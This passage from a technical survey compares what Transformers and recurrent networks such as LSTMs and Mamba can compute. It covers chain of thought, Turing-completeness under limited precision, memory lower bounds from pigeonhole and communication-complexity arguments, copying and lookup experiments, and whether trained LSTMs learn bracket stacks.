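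Language models often choose tokens at random, and a chain of thought then slightly widens the range of probability distributions they can produce. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed that simple recurrent networks of constant precision with a chain of thought can produce exactly the distributions that probabilistic finite automata can. Without one, they can produce only the distributions of deterministic automata, in which the text so far determines the state.

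For example, suppose a program tosses a coin to choose between two modes and then writes a string of a's. Before each a, it continues with probability 1/2 in one mode and 1/4 in the other. If only the a's are visible, the probability of another a is 3/8 at the start, 5/12 after one a and 9/20 after two. It keeps rising towards 1/2 and never repeats, so a deterministic automaton would need infinitely many states. A network with no stack or tape can produce the same distribution by first writing down its mode, because it then needs only one continuation probability for each mode. Deleting that note afterwards leaves the right distribution over strings of a's.

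### Retrieval is the remaining obstacle

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, studied recurrent networks with logarithmic precision. They proved that if the state grows less than linearly with input length, the network fails on long enough inputs at associative recall, and even at reporting the token at a given position. No chain of thought can help, because the question comes after the text and the network can't recover what it has discarded. A Transformer of constant size can do both tasks without writing out intermediate steps.

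Other tasks depend on retrieval less obviously, such as deciding whether a graph, given as a list of edges, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. Wen and colleagues turn a string of bits into a graph with one node per bit and two hubs. They connect each node to one hub if its bit is 0 and to the other if its bit is 1. The last edge joins nodes $k$ and $k+1$. If their bits differ, this edge connects the two hubs' groups and makes the graph a tree. If their bits are the same, it creates a loop and leaves the groups unconnected. Since $k$ could be anywhere, a recurrent network must have kept nearly the whole string in memory when it reaches this edge. A Transformer can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the graph and looking up each next edge in the input.

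A chain of thought makes recurrent networks more powerful. With logarithmic precision, even a linear RNN of constant size can then run, for polynomially many steps, any program that needs only logarithmic memory. But a Transformer of comparable size can simulate any constant-size recurrent network that uses a chain of thought, by writing out each update piece by piece, so any advantage in what the two can compute belongs to the Transformer.

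Wen and colleagues also proved that either of two additions closes the gap. One is a search tool that returns the first match in the text for a search pattern the network writes. The other is a single attention layer on top of the recurrent network. With either addition and a chain of thought, a linear RNN can solve every problem in P.

Their 2024 experiments used Mamba, a recurrent architecture that allows parallel training, instead of an LSTM. Neither Mamba nor the Transformer succeeded on the tree task without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes, and the Transformer did consistently better. Search queries brought both models close to perfect accuracy. But the theorem does not explain Mamba's decline, because a 64-node graph of this kind contains only about 60 bits, which two 32-bit numbers could hold.

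Wen and colleagues also tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Adding as many as six other paragraphs in random order hurt the Mamba model's performance most. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, every model's performance stayed steady, so the difficulty came from retrieving the relevant information and not from length alone.

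### Fixed weights and a growing window

Merrill and Sabharwal's Transformer needs numbers with more bits for longer computations. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes this requirement. Its Transformer has a fixed number of weights with a fixed number of bits each, and it computes each new token from only the last $s$ tokens. This window works as a queue: each new token joins at one end, and the oldest drops out at the other. A finite automaton with an unlimited queue is as powerful as a Turing machine because it can cycle the contents of the tape through the queue.

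Each token contains a tape symbol and the machine's current state. An attention head fetches the symbol from the oldest token, and the feed-forward network uses that symbol and the newest token's state to look up the rule. If the window holds 1, 0, 1, 1 from oldest to newest and the rule replaces the first 1 with 0, the window becomes 0, 1, 1, 0. Moving the tape head backwards requires cycling through almost the whole window, so simulating $t$ steps on $s$ cells can take about $t \times s$ tokens.

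Li and Wang proved that when the window length $s(n)$ is at least the length of the input, these Transformers can solve exactly the problems in SPACE[$s(n)$]. The window has to grow with the memory a task needs, but not with its running time. For example, trying every setting of 50 switches takes about $10^{15}$ trials, but the window only has to hold the current setting.

An LSTM of constant precision has nothing comparable. Giving it more memory requires adding units, and therefore weights. The table compares the results for the two architectures.

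| Model with chain of thought | Precision | Written steps | Power | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Logarithmic | Logarithmic | At most logarithmic space | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Transformer | Logarithmic | Linear | All regular languages and some others | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Transformer | Logarithmic | Polynomial | Exactly P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Transformer with window $s(n)$ | Constant | Unlimited | Exactly SPACE[$s(n)$] | Li and Wang |
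| Recurrent network | Constant | Unlimited | Probabilistic finite automata | Nowak and colleagues |
| Recurrent network, state smaller than the input | Logarithmic | Unlimited | Cannot look up an arbitrary earlier token | Wen and colleagues |

### An apparent contradiction

Qiao, Yu and colleagues proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026) that a single Transformer of finite precision is not Turing-complete, even with an unlimited chain of thought. It cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length.

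In the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1, each extra 1 changes the answer. The Transformer in the proof uses rotary positional encoding, as many current models do. This encoding represents the distance between two tokens as an angle of rotation. Rounding makes these rotations repeat exactly. With three decimals, $2\pi$ becomes 6.282, so a rotation of 0.001 per token returns to its starting point after 6,282 tokens. In a long enough sum, extra tokens therefore get the same attention scores as earlier ones.

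The number of matching tokens could still reveal the length, but the softmax loses that information too. It divides each term by the total of all the terms. The largest number this format allows is 1,000, which the total reaches with a million terms of 0.001. With more terms, the total overflows and every attention weight becomes 0. The network then writes the same text for two sums with different answers.

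Li and Wang's theorem also assumes constant precision, but the two proofs describe different objects:

| | Li and Wang | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Length $s(n)$, longer for larger tasks; older tokens drop out | All text so far |
| Positions | A new encoding for each window length, marking the oldest token | One rotary encoding for every length, which repeats |
| Attention | Hard | Softmax, whose total can overflow |

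Li and Wang's Transformer must identify the oldest token in its window, and the distance to that token depends on the window's length. They therefore use an explicit formula to change the positional encoding whenever the window grows, and keep every other parameter fixed. Qiao and colleagues do not allow the positional encoding to change with the window's length.

Both theorems can therefore be true. Qiao and colleagues use the strict definition, which requires one unchanging network to handle every input. Li and Wang's result is closer to what people mean when they call a laptop Turing-complete, where the processor stays the same and the memory grows as needed. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object that a Transformer with a longer window is a different model, and that a family of models does not establish Turing-completeness. They are right under the strict definition, but Li and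 Wang's models differ only in a simple formula for positions, so a longer window adds memory but no knowledge of the task.

The incompleteness proof matters little for texts of realistic length. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and no text will be long enough to make the softmax total exceed it.

### When the text outgrows the window

Deployed models have a fixed maximum window, so what they can compute also depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits. Cui and colleagues proved that if the model replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the whole system can recognise only regular languages, which puts it in the same position as a recurrent network. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) likewise compares shortening a chain of thought to the way an LSTM must learn to forget.

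If the software instead keeps the full text in an external queue, feeding the model from the front and appending its output at the back, the system can solve any problem that needs only linear memory, even with a window of two tokens. An LSTM could replace the Transformer here, since a finite table is enough to map each pair of tokens to an output token. The software provides the memory, so this setup gives neither architecture an advantage.

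Summaries can still work well when the task needs little memory. In Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiments, small Transformers that used summaries to keep the context short reliably solved very hard puzzles, unlike models of the same size that kept the whole record.

### Transformers were ahead before they reasoned in text

Chain of thought cannot have caused the Transformer's original lead. The Transformer beat LSTM systems at translation in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues measured its advantage at predicting text in 2020. Merrill and Sabharwal credit no work on written intermediate steps from before 2021. The 2017 and 2020 tests also didn't let the models write out intermediate steps.

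Writing out intermediate steps may have helped Transformers stay ahead, because it lets them track state, though they must write more tokens to do so. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* notes that leading models increasingly rely on such reasoning. The evidence that it helped is indirect, because the theorems concern expressivity and Wen and colleagues' experiments compared Transformers with Mamba, not with an LSTM trained to reason in text.

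Transformers could access earlier text directly before chain of thought was introduced. Attention retrieves a name from a news article in the same way as it retrieves an intermediate step the model has written. Khandelwal and colleagues had already found in 2018 that an LSTM language model had difficulty repeating words from far back in the text. Access to earlier text is therefore a more likely explanation for the original performance gap than writing out intermediate steps.

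## What can a memory of fixed size not hold?

After a recurrent network reads a text, its hidden state is its only record of that text. If two texts lead to the same state, the network gives the same answers about both, whatever it reads next. If there are more texts than states, at least two texts must share a state. This pigeonhole argument explains why no finite automaton can match brackets nested to any depth. It also shows how large a hidden state must be for more practical tasks, such as copying a text or finding one item in it.

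### Copying a string

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, applied the argument to copying. A network reads $L$ random symbols from an alphabet of $D$ symbols and then has to write them out again. Once the input ends, the state determines everything the network writes, so a network with $S$ possible states can write at most $S$ different strings. All $D^L$ inputs are equally likely, so

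$$
\Pr[\text{perfect copy}] \le \frac{S}{D^L}.
$$

A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits of information. A network whose state holds ten bits fewer than that can copy at most about one in a thousand such strings. Adding weights doesn't help, because training fixes them before the network reads the string, so they cannot store it.

A two-layer Transformer can copy a string without storing it in a summary. It takes the last $n$ symbols it has written, finds where the same $n$ symbols occur in the input, and writes the symbol that follows them there. This fails only if the input contains the same run of $n$ symbols twice. For random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$, which is less than 1% for 300 letters and $n = 5$. The network's width needs to grow only with $n \log D$, so a small increase in width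 allows much longer strings.

Trained Transformers appear to use this method. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated runs of symbols into the input, accuracy held steady for runs of up to four symbols and began to drop at five. A Transformer with a positional encoding designed for the task, trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, copied strings of 1,000 almost perfectly. The LSTM and Mamba also learned to copy the short strings, but their accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training.

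### Looking up one symbol

Wen and colleagues' results show that when the question comes after the text, a network that needs only one symbol from the text can't get by with less memory. In the index lookup task, a model reads $N$ symbols followed by a number $i$, and has to output the $i$-th symbol. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues worked out the state size this task requires using communication complexity, the theory of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together.

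Suppose Alice has a string of $N$ bits and Bob has a position $i$. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob then has to name the $i$-th bit. If a recurrent network can do index lookup, they can use it as follows:

1. Alice runs the network on her string and sends Bob the final hidden state. If the state consists of $m$ numbers of $p$ bits each, her message has $mp$ bits.
2. Bob starts the network from that state, feeds it $i$, and reads off the answer.

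But no message of fewer than $N$ bits can always work. There would be fewer messages than strings, so Alice would have to send the same message for two different strings. Those strings differ in at least one position, and if Bob asks about that position, he gets the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. Therefore

$$
mp \ge N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \ge \frac{N}{p}.
$$

The proof holds for any update rule, even one that changes at every step, so it covers the LSTM and every other network with a fixed-size state. Tolerating some errors reduces the memory required only by a constant factor. By a standard result in information theory, a network that is right 90% of the time still needs about $0.53N$ bits. The bound also applies to associative recall, where Alice's bits are the items paired with a list of cues and Bob's question is one of those cues.

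A one-layer Transformer can do index lookup with a width proportional to $\log N$. Its key-value cache has an entry for every symbol, so the only difficulty is directing attention to the right one. With keys all at right angles to each other, a query pointing along one key would have a dot product of zero with all the rest. This would require a width proportional to $N$, because a $k$-dimensional space has room for only $k$ such keys.

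Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore use vectors that are only nearly at right angles, since the number of those grows exponentially with $k$. To find them, one can fill $N$ vectors with entries of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $-1/\sqrt{k}$ at random. The dot product of a vector with itself is exactly 1. The dot product of two different vectors is an average of $k$ random signs, so it is usually close to 0. If

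$$
k = \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\ln(2N),
$$

there is at least an even chance that no two vectors have a dot product larger than $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1/4$, doubling the length of the text adds only 89 entries.

The $j$-th vector serves both as the key for position $j$ and as the representation of the number $j$ in a question. The network multiplies the query by a constant $\eta$, so the score is at least $3\eta/4$ at the right position and at most $\eta/4$ at every other. The softmax then gives the right symbol a weight of at least

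$$
\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\eta/2}},
$$

which exceeds 3/4 if $\eta > 2\ln(3N)$, or about 20 for 8,000 symbols. The values spell out each symbol in binary. In the weighted average, a bit that should be 1 comes out above 3/4 and a bit that should be 0 comes out below 1/4, so the feed-forward network only has to round.

The random vectors are wider than necessary. For 8,000 positions, the formula gives about 1,240 entries, but the binary position codes that Brösamle and Eckstein use would need only 13.

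### Failure long before the limit

For networks of ordinary size, the bound rules out index lookup only on fairly long texts. A state of 128 numbers with 64 bits each has 8,192 bits, so the limit is 8,192 binary symbols. An LSTM layer of 128 units carries 256 numbers, so it has the same limit at the more usual 32 bits per number. A larger alphabet lowers the limit. With 64 different symbols, each takes six bits, so the limit is 1,365 symbols.

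In their 2024 experiments, Bhattamishra and colleagues used 64 symbols and strings of length 20 to 400. One-layer Transformers of width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps. LSTMs and four other recurrent models, with up to six layers and widths of up to 256, got worse beyond length 100 and did not learn the task even with ten times as many steps. Widening Mamba steadily improved its accuracy, but at a width of 1,024 it was still far behind the small Transformer. Widening the LSTM did not help, and it stayed at chance on strings longer than 100.

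A string of 100 such symbols contains 600 bits, which would fill less than 4% of the 16,384 bits in the state of a single LSTM layer of width 256 at 32-bit precision. Similarly, Jelassi and colleagues found that their LSTM learned to copy short strings but not strings of 300 letters, although 45 numbers of 32 bits would be enough to store one and the network had some 40 million parameters. The pigeonhole argument can't explain either failure.

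Later work on linear RNNs shows how much can depend on training. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba could solve long recall tasks it had previously struggled with once they searched more carefully for a good learning rate. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, gave small linear RNNs four pairs to remember, then distracting material, then a question. Accuracy was 2.1%, about the same as guessing. When they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, accuracy rose to 100% with the same architecture, so the memory had already been large enough. This training worked in seven runs out of ten, compared with one in ten without it.

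Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much trained recurrent networks can hold. They fed each network a vector of 64 random numbers and trained it to reproduce the vector some steps later. All the architectures, including the LSTM, succeeded with 64 or more units per layer and failed with fewer, so they could hold about one real number per unit.

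Collins and colleagues nevertheless concluded that memory for the input was not a practical bottleneck. When they trained the networks on Wikipedia text, the loss depended on the number of parameters, not the number of units. But they compared only recurrent networks, none of which had a memory that grew with the text, so the experiment could not show how much such a memory would help.

### Comparing strings and finding the nearest match

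Checking whether the two halves of a string are equal also requires a large state. If Alice has the first half and Bob the second, the pigeonhole argument gives $mp \ge N/2$. A two-layer Transformer can do this check with width proportional to $\log N$. In the first layer, each position in the second half attends to its counterpart in the first half and records a 1 if the symbols differ. The second layer averages these records, and the result is 0 only if the halves match. Like counting, this averaging needs precision that grows with $\log N$.

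Unlike the index lookup bound, this one no longer holds if a small chance of error is allowed. Alice can treat her half as a large number, divide it by a randomly chosen prime, and send Bob the prime and the remainder. Bob then divides his half by the same prime. If the remainders differ, so do the halves, and if the remainders match, the halves are almost certainly equal. The message takes only about $\log N$ bits, and a recurrent network could in principle compute the remainder one symbol at a time.

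Equality is also hard to test fairly. If the unequal examples have random second halves, a model can almost always detect the difference from the first few symbols of each half. If the halves differ in exactly one place, counting how often each symbol occurs is enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried both. All the models were nearly perfect on the examples with a single difference, at lengths up to 400. On the examples with random halves, the LSTM had trouble beyond 100 symbols, even though remembering the first few would have been enough, so this failure doesn't reflect a lack of memory either.

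The nearest-neighbour task is more like what language models do when they learn from examples in a prompt. A model reads a list of labelled vectors, then a new vector, and must output the label of the listed vector closest to the new one. If the new vector is an exact copy of a listed one, this is associative recall. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs $m \ge N/2p$, while a two-layer Transformer needs a width proportional to $\log N$, provided the closest vector is closer than the others by a large enough margin.

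The Transformer's first layer finds the vector closest to the new one and retrieves the position of its label, and the second layer uses that position to fetch the label. Because the new vector is closest to itself, the construction subtracts a large multiple of the match between positions, so that a token scores badly against its own key.

### A task that needs a second attention layer

Communication complexity also yields a task that favours recurrent networks over one-layer Transformers. In a single attention layer, the tokens affect the output only through the sums in the numerator and denominator of the weighted average. Alice and Bob can therefore split the tokens in any way, add up their own shares, and exchange the totals. The exchange takes at most $3m(p + \log N)H$ bits for $H$ heads of width $m$.

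Consider Dyck-(2,2), the strings of matched round and square brackets nested at most two deep. Alice gets the symbols in odd positions and Bob those in even positions. In a valid string, Alice's symbols determine Bob's. For ([][]), Alice has an opening round bracket and two closing square ones. Each closing square bracket needs an opening one just before it, and the last symbol must close the round bracket. So if Alice has her half of one valid string and Bob has his half of another, the combination is always invalid. There are $2^{N-1}$ valid strings of length $N$, and Alice and Bob must exchange at least $N - 1$ bits to rule out every such mixture. It follows that

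$$
mH \ge \frac{N-1}{3(p + \log N)}.
$$

A recurrent network only has to distinguish seven possible stack contents, however long the string is. Two-layer Transformers can also do the task without growing in proportion to $N$.

Trained networks showed the same ordering. One-layer Transformers of width 256 were nearly perfect up to 100 symbols but had difficulty with longer strings, while LSTMs and two-layer Transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect up to 400. The one-layer Transformers again failed well before the proved limit, since the formula requires a width of only four at 400 symbols and 32 bits.

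Language models have many layers, so this result is weak evidence against them. The method of exchanging totals does not extend to two layers, and Bhattamishra and colleagues left open whether deeper Transformers have similar limits. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first unconditional limit for deeper Transformers. For any fixed $L$, a masked Transformer with $L$ layers needs a width that grows polynomially with the length of the text to apply $L$ functions one after another, such as following a chain of references from one table to the next.

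### When the question comes first

Index lookup becomes easy for a recurrent network if the index comes before the string. The network then has to remember only the index, its current position, and the symbol once it arrives. For a string of 8,192 binary symbols, this takes 27 bits instead of 8,192.

Jelassi and colleagues confirmed that the order matters. They trained models to find a short run of symbols in a string and output what followed it. When the models were given the run after the string, the recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When they were given the run first, the recurrent models were perfect at every length tested and beat some of the Transformers.

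Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, repeated the prompt so that, on the second reading, the network already had the question in its state and could pick out what it needed. They also showed that the memory needed to decide whether two sets share a member depends on whether the smaller set comes first.

Ordinary text seldom indicates which details will be needed later. Jelassi and colleagues gave publicly available models a phone book followed by a name from it, and the models had to produce the matching number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models predicted ordinary text slightly better than Transformers of the same size. Models with similar average perplexity can therefore differ greatly in how well they retrieve information.

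### Shorter descriptions of the same language

The gap between $\log N$ and $N$ in index lookup is exponential, but each Transformer in that proof works only on inputs up to a chosen length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a similar gap for formal languages, where one network must handle strings of every length. For some languages, the smallest recurrent network is exponentially larger than a Transformer that recognises the same language, and the smallest finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger.

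Their proof uses strings of numbered cells, such as 00a#01b#10b#11a#. To check the numbering, each # attends to the previous # and compares the binary numbers in their two cells. A Transformer whose size is polynomial in $n$ can therefore enforce rows of $2^n$ cells. If the string has several rows, a cell can also attend to the most recent cell with the same number, which is directly above it. This lets the Transformer check that each row follows from the one before, as successive steps of a Turing machine would. Bergsträßer and colleagues chose a machine that counts through every number of $2^n$ bits, so the shortest valid string has at least $2^{2^n}$ rows.

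If a finite automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states. A longer string would take it through some state twice, and it would still accept the string without the symbols between those two visits. An automaton for this language therefore needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states, and a recurrent network needs at least $2^n$ bits of state. For $n = 20$, that is about a million bits.

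For $n = 20$, the shortest valid string is far too long for anyone to store, so a network that rejected everything would be right on every string it could ever receive. But the exponential gap remains for much shorter strings. If the rule is only that there are two rows and the second repeats the first, the Transformer can stay just as small, while a recurrent network still needs $2^n$ bits to remember the first row.

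The theorem assumes hard attention that picks a single token, and it concerns only languages that both kinds of network can recognise, so it does not cover parity. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to softmax attention and whether training can find such compact networks. Compactness also makes the networks hard to check. Even deciding whether one of these Transformers accepts any string at all takes doubly exponential time under standard assumptions, while the same question is easy to answer for a finite automaton.

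### Is the comparison fair?

In all these results, the Transformer's memory grows with the text and the recurrent network's does not. Bhattamishra and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that researchers normally compare language models with equal numbers of parameters, such as a Transformer and a recurrent model with 7 billion each. That is a good reason to ask what each can do with a given number of parameters, but it doesn't show that the Transformer uses its memory better. Its cache stores as much for each token as the state of an LSTM of the same width and depth stores for the whole text.

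Any architecture that does these tasks needs memory that grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues point out that their copying construction needs memory roughly proportional to the length of the string, which is close to the minimum the pigeonhole argument allows. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves a similar limit for attention itself. The proof stores a table of bits as the values of $n$ tokens and gives the tokens nearly perpendicular keys, so that any row can be read with the matching query. Any method that reproduces attention's output, even approximately, must therefore keep a number of bits proportional to $nd$ for $n$ tokens with keys and values of $d$ entries, as long as $d$ is at least a modest multiple of $\log n$. A recurrent network that could replace attention on every input would need a state that large.

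Haris and Onak's limit concerns the worst case, and ordinary text is easier to compress than random bits. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of the passages that models had to copy, both architectures did worse, but Mamba's performance fell further. The largest Mamba model failed on every passage of 300 tokens. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso, 2026) proves that once attention can pick out single tokens sharply, no compression method is reliably more accurate than keeping a random sample of the cache, unless the method uses information about future queries. This holds however redundant the cache is.

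## Why do LSTMs fail on tasks that fit inside their memory?

Trained LSTMs often fail on texts far too short to fill their hidden state. Shi and colleagues note that transformers often beat LSTMs when both use numbers of the same precision, so limited precision does not explain the gap. They also note that both architectures make mistakes on short inputs even when their vectors are very wide, so limited memory does not explain those mistakes. They propose that LSTMs fail because they organise their memory poorly. The hidden state has room for a stack, but training does not put the stack entries in separate parts of it unless the researchers intervene. Their own results support this explanation only in part, and other researchers have found recurrent networks that organised their memory well without such help.

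### Room for a stack

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* shows how to set an LSTM's weights by hand so that it keeps a stack. The construction divides the cell state into $m$ slots, one for each level of nesting, with the oldest open bracket in slot 1. The output gate passes only the top slot to $h_t$, which the gates use at the next step to locate the top of the stack.

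- To push an opening bracket, the LSTM puts that bracket in every slot of the candidate. The input gate is 1 only for the first empty slot, so the bracket enters the cell state there and nowhere else. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the other slots keep their contents.
- To pop, the forget gate is 0 for the top slot and the empty slots after it, and 1 for the slots below. The input gate is 0.

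After the symbols ([, slot 1 holds the round bracket and slot 2 the square one. A closing square bracket empties slot 2, which leaves the round bracket on top, so the next closing bracket has to be round.

A slot could have one unit for each of the $k$ bracket types, but a binary code is much shorter. A linear output layer can't read plain binary reliably, because 111 has a 1 everywhere that 101 does. The construction therefore stores the opposite of each bit as well. The dot product of two such codes is the number of bits on which they agree, which reaches its maximum only if the codes are identical. With some extra units for adjusting the output threshold, the LSTM needs

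$$
m\,(3\lceil \log_2 k\rceil - 1)
$$

units. For 100,000 bracket types nested three deep, that is 150 units. A general-purpose construction with one unit per automaton state would need about $10^{20}$. By the pigeonhole argument, no recurrent network can do much better, since $k^m$ possible stacks need at least $(m \log_2 k)/p$ numbers of $p$ bits each.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* found that theories are wrong more often when they predict that a task is easy for Transformers than when they predict that it is hard. They often predict that a task is easy because someone has constructed a solution. LSTMs, however, did learn this task. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* trained LSTMs of exactly the width in the formula, from 6 to 100 units, to predict the next symbol. The languages had 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of three and five. After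 20 million tokens, the error in predicting closing brackets was below $10^{-4}$ for every language, on strings longer than any in training. For the larger languages, the training data covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks had not memorised a separate state for each one.

### Forcing the stack into separate places

Shi and colleagues studied how training organises a stack by using several bounded languages, including matched brackets, $a^n b^n$ and strings followed by their own reversal. For each string, they ran a pushdown automaton and recorded its state and its full stack after every symbol. The neural network read the same string and had to predict three things at each step: the next symbol, the automaton's state and the contents of every stack position, including the empty ones. The training loss was the sum

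$$
L = L_{\text{symbol}} + L_{\text{state}} + L_{\text{stack}} .
$$

They call this oracle training because the network learns from information that ordinary text does not contain. For three bracket types nested five deep, their formula gives a width of 41 numbers. That language has only 364 possible stacks, and nine bits are enough to tell them apart.

Small feed-forward networks, or readers, predicted the automaton's state and stack from the main network's output vector $h_t$. Shi and colleagues compared two arrangements:

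- In forced decomposition, they cut $h_t$ into $m + 1$ segments. One reader predicts the automaton's state from the first segment. Another predicts one stack entry from each remaining segment, using the same weights every time.
- In latent decomposition, every reader receives the whole of $h_t$, and each stack position has its own reader with its own weights. The main network can store the entries in any form that the readers can learn to decode.

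The two architectures performed similarly with forced decomposition, though the LSTM was often more accurate, especially on parity and the reversed strings. With latent decomposition, the LSTM's stack predictions became much worse, while the Transformers' changed far less. When Shi and colleagues plotted the LSTM's hidden states in two dimensions, states with different stacks tended to form separate clusters under forced decomposition, but many clusters contained several different stacks under latent decomposition. Using four layers and quadrupling the width did not solve the LSTM's problem.

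### Parsing SCAN commands

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on SCAN, a dataset of simple English commands such as "jump left and turn opposite left". The models learned shift-reduce parsing, which uses a stack to build the structure of a sentence. At each step, the parser either pushes a category for a new word or replaces categories on the stack with the category of the phrase they form. It reduces "jump left and" to a single symbol, CP, then builds "turn opposite left" on top of it and merges the two into C, a complete command. The stack never holds more than two symbols.

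The table shows the accuracy of the stack predictions and the perplexity of the next-word predictions.

| Model | Width | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, latent | Perplexity, forced | Perplexity, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Base | 91.30% | 16.61% | 2.705 | 2.705 |
| LSTM | 4 × base | 91.30% | 35.00% | 2.706 | 2.708 |
| Transformer decoder | Base | 91.02% | 76.61% | 2.710 | 2.713 |
| Transformer decoder | 4 × base | 91.30% | 90.56% | 2.708 | 2.710 |
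| Transformer encoder | Base | 99.84% | 72.39% | 1.020 | 1.014 |
| Transformer encoder | 4 × base | 99.99% | 99.29% | 1.002 | 1.001 |

Without forced decomposition, the LSTM lost 75 points at the base width and 56 at the larger one. The Transformer decoder lost 14 at the base width and less than one at the larger. Shi and colleagues call the effect on Transformers marginal, which is true only of the wider models. The encoder has access to later words, including the one it has to predict, so its perplexity is close to 1, the lowest possible value, and comparing it with the LSTM is unfair.

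### Does poor organisation explain poor language modelling?

Shi and colleagues' perplexity results do not support their conclusion that the LSTM's practical disadvantage comes from its inability to decompose its hidden state. The LSTM predicted the next word equally well in both settings, and slightly better than the decoder did, even though its stack predictions collapsed. SCAN commands may be so simple that the next word hardly depends on the stack, but in that case the experiment can't show that a badly organised stack harms language modelling.

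Besides the layout of the vector, the two settings also differ in how the stack is read. The forced setting has one shared reader for all stack positions, so what it learns about the often-filled positions near the bottom also applies to the rarely filled ones above. In the latent setting, each position has its own reader, which has to learn from scratch. A cleaner test would cut the vector into segments but give each segment its own reader. The Transformers lost the shared reader too, so its loss can't be the whole explanation, though the LSTM may have relied on it more.

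The LSTM's score of 16.61% is also strangely low. On the formal languages, Shi and colleagues averaged accuracy over all stack positions, including empty ones. In their worked SCAN example, readers that always answered "CP" for the first position and "empty" for the second would be right 10 times out of 18. If the SCAN score is the same kind of average, the LSTM's readers probably did worse than constant answers would have. That would suggest that training failed outright, rather than that the LSTM stored the stack in a disorganised way. The score is less surprising if it counts only stacks that are right in every position.

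### LSTMs that learned to track brackets

Earlier studies disagree about how well LSTMs learn to match brackets, seemingly in part because the researchers trained them differently. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (Sennhauser and Berwick, 2018) used strings with two types of brackets. The LSTM read the beginning of a string and predicted the type of one closing bracket. With 50 units, it was wrong only 0.38% of the time.

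These networks had learned which brackets they could forget. Sennhauser and Berwick trained a classifier to recover earlier brackets from the hidden state. For the fourth-to-last symbol, it got the type wrong less than 1.8% of the time if the bracket still mattered, but 33% of the time if it belonged to a pair that had already closed. However, the number of units needed to keep the error below 5% grew exponentially with nesting depth, whereas the hand-built stack grows only in proportion to depth. Networks with ten units also made five to six times as many errors on depths and distances missing from the training data. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that LSTMs do not learn the underlying rules.

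In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) got better results by limiting the nesting depth to ten and training the LSTM to predict, after every symbol, which symbols could legally come next. The training strings had at most 50 symbols. On strings of 102 to 150 symbols, the LSTM made no mistakes in 96.0% of those with two bracket types and 87.0% of those with four.

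Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained ten linear readers together with the network, each predicting one stack position from the whole hidden state. This setup is very close to Shi and colleagues' latent setting, yet the readers recovered the stack, even for strings longer than those in training. An LSTM can therefore keep a readable stack without separate segments or a shared reader, at least for two bracket types. The results could conflict because Shi and colleagues used more bracket types, between 3 and 20, or because they used a single learning rate, while Bhattamishra and colleagues tuned their models and reported the five best configurations.

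Feedback at every step may also have helped. Sennhauser and Berwick gave their network only one answer per string, which provided little information about how to handle the brackets before it. A separate model trained to read the current nesting depth from their 50-unit network was off by 1.34 levels on average. Bhattamishra and colleagues, who gave feedback after every symbol, could recover the depth perfectly. Shi and colleagues found that both architectures learned much better from step-by-step supervision than from a single label for whether the whole string was valid.

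Some failures do come from networks that are too small. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng et al., 2021) compared one-layer LSTMs with two-layer Transformers at widths of 10, 30 and 50. The Transformer's accuracy on closing brackets was above 94% in all 16 languages. The LSTM's was below 80% in three of them, for which the hand-built stack would need more than 50 units: 210 for 32 bracket types nested 15 deep, 200 for 128 types nested 10 deep, and 300 for 128 types nested 15 deep.

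Even the largest of those stacks would fit in 50 numbers of 32 bits, since it takes about 105 bits and they hold 1,600. But the LSTM would have to store several stack entries in the same numbers. Training can find denser codes than the hand-built one. The construction uses 80 units for eight types nested ten deep, but Yao and colleagues' LSTM was more than 95% accurate on that task with 50 units, on strings longer than those in training.

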